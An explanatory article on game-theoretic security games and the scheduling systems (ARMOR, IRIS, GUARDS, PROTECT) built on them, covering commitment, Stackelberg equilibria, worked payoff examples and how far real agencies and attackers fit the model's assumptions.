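# Security games for scheduling air marshals, port patrols and other protection: why the models assume commitment, and how real attackers differ

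## What is a security game, and which patrols have been scheduled with one?

A security game is a mathematical model of a defender with too few guards to protect every target and an attacker who chooses where to strike. It comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Since 2007, several American agencies have used software based on these games to decide which airport roads get a checkpoint, which flights carry an armed marshal and which parts of a harbour a patrol boat visits. The software chooses at random, with probabilities calculated from each target's value and the attacker's likely response.

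The designers of these systems assume that the agency sets its probabilities first and that the attacker learns them before choosing a target. In practice, both assumptions may be false. Researchers have studied how much they matter ever since the first systems went into use.

### Too many targets, too few guards

Los Angeles International Airport has eight terminals and served 60 to 70 million passengers a year when its police adopted the new method. The police had too few officers to cover the whole airport at once. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts undercover armed officers on passenger aircraft, has the same shortage on a larger scale. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, put the numbers at thousands of marshals for tens of thousands of commercial flights a day. The Coast Guard cannot keep boats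 at every important port site around the clock.

A fixed rota makes the shortage worse, because anyone who watches for a few weeks can learn where the gaps are and plan an attack for one of them. The natural remedy is to vary the rota. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) gives the example of placing two checkpoints between 8 and 11 a.m., on roads 1 and 2 on Monday, roads 1 and 3 on Tuesday, and so on.

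Choosing how to vary patrols is harder. A lottery with equal odds gives a quiet terminal as much protection as a crowded one. Weighting the odds by each terminal's value is better, but Jain and colleagues object that this still ignores the attacker's ability to adapt. If the police concentrate on the most valuable terminal, the next most valuable may become the best target. Officers who draw up "random" rosters by hand also slip into patterns without noticing, because people are poor at producing random sequences. The agency needs odds that still protect the terminals well after the attacker has adapted to them.

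### Targets, resources and payoffs

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) formally define security games in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. The attacker picks one of several targets, such as flights or terminals. The defender has a smaller number of resources, such as marshals, dog teams or boats. One resource may have to cover several targets together. For example, a marshal who flies out must fly back, so the smallest useful assignment is a tour of two flights. The airport problem is simpler because each dog team covers one terminal and the teams are interchangeable.

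Every target has four payoffs, which are numbers for how good or bad an outcome is. The defender and the attacker each have one payoff for an attack on the target when a resource covers it and another for an attack when none does. In an example from Jain and colleagues, an attack on a covered target gives the defender 5 and the attacker −10, while an attack on an uncovered target gives the defender −20 and the attacker 30.

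The definition requires that covering a target always help the defender and hurt the attacker. It also requires that the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether a resource covers it, so an unopposed attack on terminal 1 is equally bad for the police whether their dogs were at terminal 2 or terminal 3.

A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as when an outcome is worth 50 to the Coast Guard and −50 to the attacker. The illustration above is not zero-sum, since the defender loses 20 from an unopposed attack and the attacker gains 30. Allowing such asymmetry is useful because a terrorist who fails may still value the publicity, but it requires someone to estimate the attacker's payoffs separately. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, began their work for the Coast Guard with a zero-sum model for simplicity and expected to relax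 that assumption later.

### From a roster to a probability

A pure strategy is one definite action. The attacker chooses a target, and the defender chooses a complete assignment, such as three dog teams at terminals 1, 3 and 6. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. A simple example, though not a very good strategy, is for the police to toss a coin each morning and send the dogs to terminals 1, 3 and 6 on heads and to terminals 2, 4 and 6 on tails.

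We can see why from each terminal's coverage probability, which is the chance that a resource protects it at the time of an attack. This is the sum of the probabilities of all the assignments that include that terminal. Under the coin toss, terminal 6 has a coverage probability of 1, terminals 1 to 4 have 0.5 each, and terminals 5, 7 and 8 have 0.

Coverage probabilities are much easier to handle than rosters. With ten marshals and a hundred flights, and one marshal to a flight, there are more than 17 trillion possible assignments but only a hundred coverage probabilities. Since payoffs depend only on the attacked target and its protection, those hundred numbers are enough to work out what either side can expect. (Whether any real roster produces a given set of probabilities is a separate matter, and with tours it can be a difficult one.)

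If a target has coverage probability *c*, then for either player

**expected payoff = *c* × (covered payoff) + (1 − *c*) × (uncovered payoff).**

Using the payoffs from the illustration by Jain and colleagues, suppose guards are present at the target half the time. The defender then expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−20) = −7.5 from an attack, and the attacker expects 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 30 = 10. Raising the coverage to 0.75 reduces the attacker's expected payoff to zero, so an attacker who values staying at home at zero has no reason to prefer attacking. The defender would still expect to lose 1.25 if an attack came.

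### Best responses and two kinds of equilibrium

A player's best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other side's strategy. If all eight terminals are equally valuable, the attacker's best response to the coin-tossing police is to attack terminal 5, 7 or 8, because no dog ever goes there.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is the standard solution when the two sides choose without seeing each other's choice. When police have one dog team for two identical terminals, A and B, no pair of fixed choices (pure strategies) is stable. If the team always goes to A, the attacker will choose B, but then the police would do better at B, and the attacker would switch to A. In the Nash equilibrium, each side picks a terminal by tossing a fair coin.

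In a Stackelberg game the choices come in order. A leader commits to a strategy, which means fixing it before the other side chooses, with no possibility of going back on it. A follower observes the commitment and responds. In the security version the defender leads with a mixed strategy and the attacker follows with a target. What the attacker observes is the odds and not the day's draw: he may know that terminal 6 has dogs on six days out of ten without knowing whether today is one of them. An and Tambe, in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG)*, add that the defender may play the same mixed strategy for months, and that a single attack ends the game. (Why a defender should want to lead at all is the subject of the next section.)

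The designers of these systems compute the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which is the leader's best commitment given that the follower responds optimally and breaks ties in the leader's favour. *Stackelberg Security Games*, by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, gives an example with four targets and two guards. Each guard can protect any one target, so the four coverage probabilities must add up to 2. The last column shows the equilibrium.

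| Target | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | −4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | −2 | −10 | −5 | 10 | 2/3 |

With these coverage probabilities, the formula gives the attacker an expected payoff of exactly zero at all four targets, so he is indifferent among them. But the defender loses 0.5 on average if he attacks target 1 and about 4.7 if he attacks target 4. Under the tie-breaking rule, he attacks target 1.

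Assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor makes the best solution well defined, and in most cases it does not require any goodwill from the attacker. The standard argument is that the defender can move a little coverage from target 1 to the other three. Target 1 then becomes strictly the attacker's best choice, so there is no tie to break, and the defender's expected loss rises only in proportion to the amount moved.

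If the defender instead used the same two guards to give every target a coverage probability of one half, the attacker would expect 2.5 at target 4 and zero or less at the others. He would attack target 4, and the defender would expect to lose 6.

### Where the model came from

The name comes from the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets in which one firm moves first and its rivals adjust to it. The idea reached security through arms control. From the 1960s, game theorists studied inspection games, in which an inspector with limited means checks whether another party is keeping a promise, for instance under a disarmament treaty. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) let the inspector announce a mixed strategy in advance. The inspected party could not do the same, since a state that has promised to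 comply can hardly threaten in public to break its promise.

In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) surveyed the research that had grown out of this work, which by then covered auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring as well as disarmament. They too treated the inspector as a leader who announces a strategy and is bound by it. An inspection game is mostly about whether and when the other side will cheat, while a security game has many places to protect and is mainly about where the attack will come. In a security game the police force, like the inspector, commits to a strategy first.

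In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm addressed the remaining problem of how to calculate the best commitment for games of realistic size. For each of the follower's options, their method finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those that make that option a best response. It then keeps the strategy that is best for the leader overall. The four targets above require four calculations, and the one for target 1 gives the leader the best outcome.

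They also found that the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm stays fast as the game grows, when the leader is unsure which of several types of follower she faces. Game theorists call a game with this uncertainty a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The Los Angeles police needed this kind of game because they could not say whether to expect a well-financed terrorist group or an amateur. In an example by Jain and colleagues, the police assign a 20 percent chance to the terrorist group and 80 percent to the amateur, and each type has its own payoffs.

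### The deployed systems

Four systems applied the model for American agencies, all developed with computer scientist Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California. The first was ARMOR, for the Los Angeles airport police. Pita and colleagues date its trial use for road checkpoints to August 2007 and its use for dog patrols to that November. IRIS followed for the air marshals. In *IRIS*, Tsai, Rathi and colleagues describe it as a scheduling assistant meant to remove the weak points created by assigning officers predictably.

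Of these systems, GUARDS was designed for the widest use. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for security at American airports, has to divide its staff among hundreds of security activities, and *GUARDS*, by Pita, Tambe and colleagues, describes a system designed to do this on a national scale. PROTECT, for the Coast Guard, sets when each patrol starts, which sites the boat visits and what the crew does at each one.

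| System | Agency | What it schedules | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police | Checkpoints on inbound roads; bomb-sniffing dogs in terminals | August 2007 |
| IRIS | Federal Air Marshal Service | Marshals on international flights | October 2009, in limited use |
| GUARDS | Transportation Security Administration | Security activities at airports | Under evaluation in March 2011 |
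| PROTECT | US Coast Guard | Boat patrols in ports | April 2011, Boston |

It is safer to count GUARDS as a trial than as a deployed system. In March 2011, *GUARDS and PROTECT* (An, Pita and colleagues, 2011) reported that the TSA had received the system and was testing it at one undisclosed airport, with a view to using it at more than 400. In a later overview, An and Tambe list the other three systems as deployed but describe GUARDS only as "earlier tested".

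PROTECT spread to New York in early 2012 and then to the neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*. Its designers, unlike those of the other systems, do not expect the attacker to find the best target every time.

In 2018, Sinha and colleagues still listed ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT as deployed. By then, researchers elsewhere had begun testing the same framework for traffic monitoring in Israel and drug interdiction in Chile and Argentina.

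## Why does committing to a random schedule help the defender?

In game theory, a police force usually loses nothing by letting an attacker learn how likely it is to patrol each place, and it can gain a good deal. This assumes that the attacker learns only these odds and never the day's roster.

### A small game in which commitment pays

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) works through an example that game theorists often use. The leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

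| | Follower: Left | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader: Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that the two players choose at the same time. Up gives the leader one unit more than Down in either column, so she plays Up. The follower can work this out and does better with Left against Up, so he plays Left and each player gets 1.

The leader would much rather see the follower play Right, but he will do that only if he expects Down. If she can commit to Down before he chooses, he plays Right and she gets 2. Simply telling him that she will play Down does not work. Once he had chosen Right she would gain a unit by switching to Up, and since he knows this he would ignore the announcement and play Left. She has to be unable to go back on her choice, and he has to see it before he moves. (Whether a security agency can meet these two conditions is a question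 for the next section.)

She can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If she plays Up with probability *p*, the follower expects *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, so he prefers Right as long as *p* is below one half. Against Right, the leader expects

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

She gets 2.49 when *p* is 0.49, and her payoff approaches 2.5 as *p* rises toward 0.5. Playing Down lowers her payoff by one unit each time, and she does it only to draw the follower to the right-hand column. With a mixed commitment, she needs to play Down only about half the time instead of always.

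At exactly one half, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right. The leader gets 2.5 if he plays Right but only 0.5 if he plays Left. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, she commits to exactly one half, on the assumption that he plays Right.

### The follower must see the odds and not the draw

Committing to a lottery is different from using a lottery to choose what to commit to. Suppose the leader tosses a coin in private to choose between Up and Down, then commits openly to the result. If it is Up, the follower plays Left and the leader gets 1. If it is Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. Her average is 1.5. No odds can raise this average above 2, which she could get by committing to Down without a coin.

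When the leader commits to a coin flip, the follower knows that the coin is fair, or nearly fair, but he must choose before he learns how it landed. Similarly, an attacker may know the odds behind a random patrol schedule, but he must not learn the day's assignments before he acts. If he can find out each morning where the airport's dogs are, the police are in effect committing to a new pure strategy every day, and he can attack wherever there are no dogs.

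In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock and lets her opponent know it will lose. If she commits to playing each of the three with probability one third, she breaks even on average whatever he does. She would have broken even without the commitment too, so it neither helps nor hurts. (Conitzer notes an exception: against someone who always plays scissors, she should simply play rock.)

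John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds for every two-player zero-sum game. His minimax theorem equates two amounts: the most a player can guarantee herself on average when her opponent knows her odds and responds as harmfully as he can, and the least he can hold her to when she knows his odds. A player who chooses her odds well therefore loses nothing by disclosing them. For a security agency, a fixed roster is like committing to rock, and Jain and colleagues accordingly call a deterministic policy a liability for the defender and a credible randomized one an advantage.

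### Why the best mixed commitment never does worse

The minimax theorem applies only to zero-sum games. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir studied the general case in a research report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), and a later article, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010). They proved that in any finite two-player game, the best mixed commitment gives the leader at least as high a payoff as any Nash equilibrium of the game in which both sides choose at the same time.

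The proof is short if we assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Suppose the leader commits to the odds she uses in any given Nash equilibrium. Every option the follower used with positive probability in that equilibrium is a best response to those odds. The leader's equilibrium payoff is the average of her payoffs against these options, weighted by how often he used them, so at least one of them gives her the average or more. Because he breaks ties in her favour, he picks that option or another that is at least as good for her. This commitment therefore gives her at least her Nash payoff, and so does her best commitment.

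If the follower may break ties in some other way, the leader's payoff can fall anywhere within a range. Von Stengel and Zamir showed that this range still compares well with the range of her Nash payoffs. For almost all payoff numbers, the leader's range is a single value. They also found that most of these conclusions fail with three or more players.

The best commitment also gives the leader at least as high a payoff as any correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each player which one to take, and neither can gain by disobeying. Conitzer explains the result by comparing two maximization problems. The leader's favourite correlated equilibrium maximizes her payoff under the conditions that both she and the follower are willing to obey. Her best commitment can be found by solving the same problem with only the follower's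 conditions, because a committed leader cannot disobey, and removing conditions can never lower the maximum.

### Two targets and one patrol

*PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, by Shieh, An and colleagues, gives payoffs for a security game with two targets.

| Target | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −3 | −4 | 4 |
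| 2 | 10 | −7 | −1 | 2 |

Suppose the defender has a single patrol, which can guard one target at a time, and the attacker is certain to attack one of two targets. If the patrol always guards target 1, the attacker attacks target 2 and the defender gets −7. If it always guards target 2, the attacker attacks target 1 and the defender gets −3. The most the defender can get from a fixed schedule is therefore −3.

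Now let the patrol be at target 1 with probability *c* and at target 2 with probability 1 − *c*. By the formula for expected payoffs, the attacker expects

- 4 − 8*c* from attacking target 1, and
- 3*c* − 1 from attacking target 2.

These are equal when *c* = 5/11, or about 45.5 percent. Below that value, he attacks target 1 and the defender expects 8*c* − 3, which rises with *c*. Above it, he attacks target 2 and she expects 10 − 17*c*, which falls as *c* rises. So she wants *c* as close to 5/11 as possible, whichever target she would like him to attack.

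| Patrol at target 1 | Patrol at target 2 | Attacker expects at 1 | Attacker expects at 2 | He attacks | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| 30% | 70% | 1.6 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 45% | 55% | 0.4 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5/11 | 6/11 | 4/11 | 4/11 | either | 7/11 or 25/11 |
| 46% | 54% | 0.32 | 0.38 | 2 | 2.18 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0% | −4 | 2 | 2 | −7 |

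An even split already turns a loss of 3 into a gain of 1.5. At 5/11 and 6/11 the attacker is indifferent. If he then attacks target 2, the defender expects 25/11, or about 2.27, and if he attacks target 1 she expects only 7/11, or about 0.64. (If both sides chose at the same time she would use the same odds but expect 1.16, because he would sometimes attack one target and sometimes the other.)

The defender wants the attack to be on target 2, even though she loses 7 instead of 3 if an attack there is unopposed, because the patrol is there more than half the time and stopping an attack there is worth 10 to her. To attract the attack, she has to guard target 2 a little less than she otherwise would.

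### Why target value is not enough

Weighting patrols by target value ignores the attacker's ability to adapt. In the two-target game, the defender loses 3 from an unopposed attack on target 1 and 7 from one on target 2, so a planner who weights patrols by these losses would cover target 1 on 30 percent of days and target 2 on 70 percent. The attacker then strongly prefers target 1, and the defender's expected payoff is −0.6, which is worse than if she had chosen each day's target by tossing a coin.

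Weighting the patrol by other measures of value does no better here. If the weights are what a foiled attack is worth to the defender (5 and 10), she gets −1/3. If they are what the attacker stands to gain (4 and 2), the patrol covers target 1 too often, so he attacks target 2 and she gets −4/3.

These rules fail because each uses only one column of the payoff table, while the attacker compares the two targets using both of his columns. The equation that produced 5/11 contains his payoffs at each target with and without a patrol. It doesn't include the defender's payoffs, which only determine which side of the tie she prefers. A planner who considers only what the defender could lose will therefore not arrive at 5/11.

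Basing the schedule's odds on where past attacks occurred has a similar defect. Jain and colleagues call this policy reactive and expect an intelligent attacker to stay ahead of it.

### Can the defender rely on a favourable tie?

The defender gets 25/11 only if an attacker who is indifferent between two targets chooses the one that suits the defender. Terrorists can't be expected to do that. The usual defence of this assumption is the slight shift of coverage described earlier for four targets, and here we can calculate how much that shift lowers the defender's payoff.

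If she moves a small amount ε of coverage from target 2 to target 1, the attacker's expected payoff falls by 8ε at target 1 and rises by 3ε at target 2. However small ε is, he now strictly prefers target 2, so there is no tie to break. The change lowers the defender's expected payoff by 17ε. With 46 percent coverage on target 1 and 54 percent on target 2, for example, she expects 2.18 instead of 2.27.

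The theory does not assume that the attacker breaks ties against the defender, because under that assumption she may have no best strategy. In this example, she would want *c* to be above 5/11 but as close to it as possible, and for any number above 5/11 there is another that is closer. She could approach 25/11 but never reach it.

Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that a good schedule avoids giving any target more protection than it needs, which tends to produce these ties by leaving the attacker indifferent among several targets.

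But the exact solution is risky, because a small change in the schedule can sharply reduce the defender's payoff. In the table, the defender expects 2.18 with 46 percent of patrols at target 1 and only 0.6 with 45 percent. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that such drops are normal. For almost all payoff numbers, the leader's best commitment is either a single definite action or an unstable lottery, meaning one where the follower has another best response that would leave the leader worse off. The leader should instead play a nearby lottery, which secures almost the same payoff, so von Stengel and Zamir's result still stands.

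The theorem treats every entry in the leader's payoff table as a separate number, which fits the two-target game. In larger security games, the same payoff recurs in many rosters, so the theorem does not directly cover them, but the same arithmetic produces the cliff.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, studied a leader (here, the defender) who allows for some error by the follower (the attacker). The follower may choose any option whose payoff is within a margin δ of his best, and the leader assumes he will pick the one that is worst for her. They proved that, for small margins, this caution lowers the leader's payoff by at most an amount proportional to δ, provided that for each of the follower's options, the leader could choose probabilities that make it strictly his best.

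In the two-target game, the defender's expected payoff falls by 17/11 of the margin. If she allows for an attacker who may misjudge by 0.1, she gives up about 0.15 and expects 2.12. With a margin of 0.5, she is at the even split and expects 1.5. Gan and colleagues showed that in larger games even a close approximation to the best commitment with such a margin is NP-hard to compute, whereas the ordinary best commitment is easy to find when the payoff table is small enough to write out.

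### When a slight shift is impossible

The usual justification assumes that the defender can lower coverage of one target without lowering coverage of the others. This may be false for air marshals, because a marshal on a tour of connected flights cannot skip one in the middle. Guo and colleagues trace the explicit use of this justification in security games to a 2009 paper by Christopher Kiekintveld and others. They found that later authors had applied it to games with such constraints without checking that it still held.

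In one example with four targets, a single resource can cover either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone.

| Target | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | −3 | −8 | 4 |

In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender splits the resource evenly between the two assignments. The attacker then expects a payoff of 0 at each of the first three targets and −2 at target 4. If he breaks the tie by attacking target 2, the defender expects 50.

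No schedule makes the attacker strictly prefer target 2, so the defender can't get him to attack it by shifting her coverage slightly. If she covers the group of three a little more, his expected payoff becomes negative at all three targets and is least negative at target 1. If she covers the group a little less, target 3 becomes his best choice. In both cases, her expected payoff is roughly zero.

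She can do better by ignoring target 2. If she covers the group of three slightly more than 9/14 of the time, the attacker strictly prefers target 4, and her expected payoff is about 8.8. Guo and colleagues propose a solution called an inducible Stackelberg equilibrium. In effect, it is the best commitment when the defender counts only on attacks that she can make the attacker strictly prefer. If some targets look the same to him under every schedule, she assumes that he picks the worst of them for her. In their experiments, this solution took almost the same time to compute as the standard one.

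The example depends on the coincidence that the attacker breaks even at exactly 50 percent coverage at all three grouped targets. If we raise his payoffs at target 2 by 0.01, he strictly prefers it under the even split, and the usual defence works again. But it would be rash to risk 50 on a preference of only 0.01.

Guo and colleagues also generated random games to measure how often the standard solution predicts a better result than the defender can secure. In ten settings with three or five resources and 400 to 800 targets, this happened in 18 to 38 percent of games. In 4 to 14 percent of games, the defender could have secured more with a different schedule. The payoffs were whole numbers between −5 and 5, which makes equal payoffs common. These rates would be lower with finely graded payoffs, but an agency that scores its targets on a short scale could face the same problem.

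The problem disappears under the subset property, which holds if a resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. The defender can then keep her schedule but have the patrol occasionally skip the target where she wants the attack. Coverage falls only there, so the attacker strictly prefers that target. The only other requirement is that the target had some coverage to begin with. The property holds trivially for the airport dogs, because each team covers one terminal.

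With several independent defenders, it is unclear what it would mean for the attacker to break ties in the defender's favour. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) describes two defenders, each with a target that costs a little to protect. If the attacker is indifferent between the targets, each defender assumes that he will attack the other one, and so concludes that it is best to protect nothing.

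### A solution of its own, or the equilibrium of a larger game?

Theorists can describe the best mixed commitment in two ways. It seems to Conitzer that most of them regard commitment to a pure strategy as a different game, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move. They would draw the small game at the start of this section as a tree, where the leader's choice of Up or Down forms the first two branches and the follower's reply splits each of them in two. They can then solve it by working backwards from the ends of the tree, without a new definition of a solution.

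The same approach works for mixed commitments. The leader first chooses a probability, and the solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that each player's plan is optimal from every point in the tree onwards. In this game, requiring an equilibrium also determines how the follower breaks ties. If he played Left when the leader chose exactly one half, the leader would have no best move, because she could always do better by choosing a probability a little closer to one half. An equilibrium therefore exists only if he plays Right, so the tie-break in the leader's favour needs no separate assumption.

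Conitzer accepts that this description is correct but thinks the drawbacks of relying on it alone are too great. One drawback is that no computer can store the tree, which has infinitely many branches because the leader can choose among infinitely many probabilities. Restricting her to whole percentages helps little, because with ten pure strategies there are still more than four trillion ways to divide the probability among them. Conitzer and Sandholm's method avoids the tree by working from the original payoff table.

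He also argues that the tree hides how commitment relates to the rest of game theory. In zero-sum games, the best mixed strategy to commit to is also the Nash equilibrium strategy, the one that guarantees the most against the worst response. Beyond zero-sum games, commitment and Nash equilibrium generalize that idea in different ways, and it is debatable which is more natural. Someone who sees commitment only as the equilibrium of another game will tend to think that Nash equilibrium is the only generalization. They will also read Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem as comparing two different games, when it could be read as comparing two solutions of the same game.

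Conitzer's last argument is from precedent. A correlated equilibrium can also be described as a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which the players receive signals before they act, but game theorists treat it as a solution concept in its own right because it is easier to compute and reason about in that form. He sees no good reason to treat mixed commitment differently.

For someone scheduling patrols, the two views lead to the same probabilities, and the argument from computation seems to matter most, since without it there would have been no software to deploy. Conitzer wants to keep both views. He suggests that the larger game may be the easier way to justify the solution in terms of what the players know and believe, because its tree shows explicitly who moves first and what the other side has seen before choosing.

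## Can an agency really commit, and can an attacker really observe?

Real agencies and attackers meet the model's conditions only in part. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009), in *Security Applications*, defend the model on the grounds that terrorist organizations watch their targets extensively and plan over long periods. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The agency draws its schedules again and again from fixed probabilities.
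2. It does not depart from the schedules it draws.
3. The attacker can learn the probabilities.
4. He cannot see the day's draw before he acts.
5. He then attacks the target with the highest expected payoff.

A later section covers how people actually choose targets. The other four premises concern what agencies do and what an outsider can find out, and whether they hold differs between checkpoints, boats and undercover marshals.

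### Odds that change from day to day

Jain and colleagues explain that ARMOR sets up a separate game for each time slot on each day, with payoffs that depend on conditions such as passenger numbers. The airport police therefore commit to a rule for turning those conditions into odds, rather than to a single set of odds. An attacker who plans to strike on a Monday morning has to learn the odds for Monday mornings, and a hundred days of watching includes only 14 or 15 of them.

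Once ARMOR has the odds, it draws one schedule from them. Officers can ask for another draw, though Jain and colleagues report that they rarely do. Redrawing can make the schedule easier to predict, even when the reason for it seems harmless. Suppose the police put one checkpoint on one of five roads with equal odds, and an officer redraws whenever the software picks yesterday's road, because a repeat doesn't look random. Each road still has the checkpoint on 20 percent of days, but anyone who saw yesterday's checkpoint knows that road won't have one today.

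The Los Angeles police had produced this pattern by hand. Jain and colleagues studied the schedules from before ARMOR and found that the police had never used the same checkpoint two days in a row.

### What holds an agency to its odds?

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling set out two conditions for a useful commitment. According to Huck and Müller's summary in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), the commitment has to be irreversible, and the rival has to learn of it reliably.

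The two-target game in the previous section shows why the first condition matters. The defender's best odds in that game draw the attack to target 2. On any particular day, a defender who expects this would rather send the patrol to target 2 for certain, because she would get 10 instead of an average of 2.27. But if she did this every day and the attacker found out, he would attack target 1 and she would lose 3.

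Scheduling software reduces the temptation by giving officers a finished roster. Going back to drawing up rosters by hand would also be tedious. Jain and colleagues calculate that there are 2,401 ways to assign even two dog teams working two hours each across seven terminals.

However, agencies can override the software's schedules. ARMOR lets officers force a checkpoint, forbid one, or require at least one in a given period. It can warn them if their changes have produced a checkpoint that was very unlikely under the program's odds, but they can go ahead anyway. Schedulers using IRIS can reassign air marshals by hand. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues think agencies would probably not have adopted a system without this freedom. By Schelling's standard, then, the agencies have not committed themselves, because they could abandon the routine at any time.

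The airport police seem to have kept to ARMOR's schedules. Jain and colleagues report that officers chose not to modify them, and take this as a sign that the officers thought the schedules were good. Convenience would explain it equally well, but the model only needs the police to follow the randomly drawn schedule, whatever their reason. This evidence comes from the system's developers and covers one airport. Pita and colleagues describe the theoretical effect of manual changes as an open problem.

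Officers also keep some discretion that the model leaves out. The first schedules for dog handlers specified their routes in great detail, and the handlers disliked them. Looser schedules were more popular, but they let handlers choose parts of their routes, and people tend to fall into patterns.

Some departures from the odds are sensible. If the police learn of a plot against a particular terminal, they can force a patrol there or raise the terminal's payoffs in the model. The plotters may have chosen their target by studying the usual odds, but the police now have better information about them than the model contains.

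### Patrols that never happen

An agency can also depart unintentionally from the probabilities it committed to. For example, a Coast Guard boat guarding a ferry terminal may have to leave to answer a distress call.

Suppose emergencies call away one patrol in ten at random in the two-target game, and the attacker learns how often the boat actually appears. Coverage falls to about 41 percent at target 1 and 49 percent at target 2. The attacker expects 0.73 from target 1 and 0.53 from target 2, so he switches to target 1. The defender's expected payoff drops from 2.27 to 0.27.

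Most of this loss occurs because the attacker switches targets. If the defender had planned for the cancellations, she would have assigned the patrol to target 1 on 47.5 percent of days. The attacker would again have been indifferent between the targets, and with the tie broken in her favour as usual, the defender's expected payoff would have been 1.04. An agency should therefore base its calculations on the patrols it completes rather than those it orders.

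Cancellations do more damage if the attacker can see or cause them. He could make a false distress call to draw the boat away, and the average odds of meeting a patrol would then no longer reflect his risk.

An agency may be able to commit only loosely, for instance to having dogs in a terminal on 40 to 60 percent of mornings. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, in *The Limits of Commitment*, study leaders who can commit to a set of actions without fixing which one they will take. If the sets are non-overlapping intervals that together cover all the leader's actions, her payoff lies between what she would get with full commitment and with none. If the same holds for patrols, a loose commitment is still worth making.

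### How much can a watcher learn?

Schelling's second condition is that the rival learns of the commitment. The inspector in Maschler's 1966 model announces the odds, but security agencies keep theirs secret, so an attacker has to work them out. The Federal Air Marshal Service does not disclose how it calculates the risk to a flight, and both ARMOR and IRIS run on computers with no network connection.

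Counting patrols is a slow way to estimate how often they occur. If a terminal has dogs half the time and an attacker checks once a day for *n* days, his estimate will typically be wrong by about 50/√*n* percentage points.

| Days of watching | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 6 | 20 points |
| 14 | 13 points |
| 92 | 5 points |
| 10,000 (27 years) | 0.5 points |

In the two-target game, the attacker's best target changes between 45 and 46 percent coverage. No real attacker could tell those two levels apart by watching. The defender's safety margin therefore has to be several percentage points wide, but some observers will still misjudge the coverage by more than the margin.

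Patterns are far easier to detect. If the police chose one of five roads at random each day, there would be only about a 1 percent chance that they would go three weeks without using the same road two days in a row. A watcher who sees no such repeats can be fairly confident that the police avoid them.

Jain and colleagues simulated an attacker who watches a single checkpoint move among five roads for up to 100 days and looks for simple patterns. The police did better with ARMOR's odds than with a cyclic schedule or a random one without repeats, because the attacker could predict those schedules more easily. Surveillance is therefore a strong reason to randomize, but a weaker reason to assume that the attacker knows the exact odds.

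### Undercover marshals

Air marshals are the hardest case for the model, because they travel in plain clothes and an observer can't be sure of recognizing them. Suppose one flight in twenty on a route carries a marshal. Even an observer who could always recognize a marshal would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none in twenty flights.

Korzhyk and colleagues accept this objection. They write that an attacker may not bother to gather information that is hard to get, especially if the officers are undercover and he has no insider to ask. A game in which both sides choose at the same time may then describe the situation better.

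One reply is that the attacker may have an insider. Jain and colleagues say the airport police and the air marshals both worry about this. But an insider who can reveal how often marshals fly a route may also be able to reveal who is flying tomorrow, in which case the third premise would hold but the fourth would fail.

An attacker might also learn from public sources. Korzhyk and colleagues cite an al-Qaeda training manual, released by the US Department of Justice in 2001, as evidence that terrorists collect much of their planning information this way. Public records show that the air marshal service employs thousands of marshals, and anyone can estimate average coverage by comparing that figure with the number of flights. But the model assumes the attacker knows the coverage of particular flights. Watching for more months would help him little, because he can't see which flights carry marshals.

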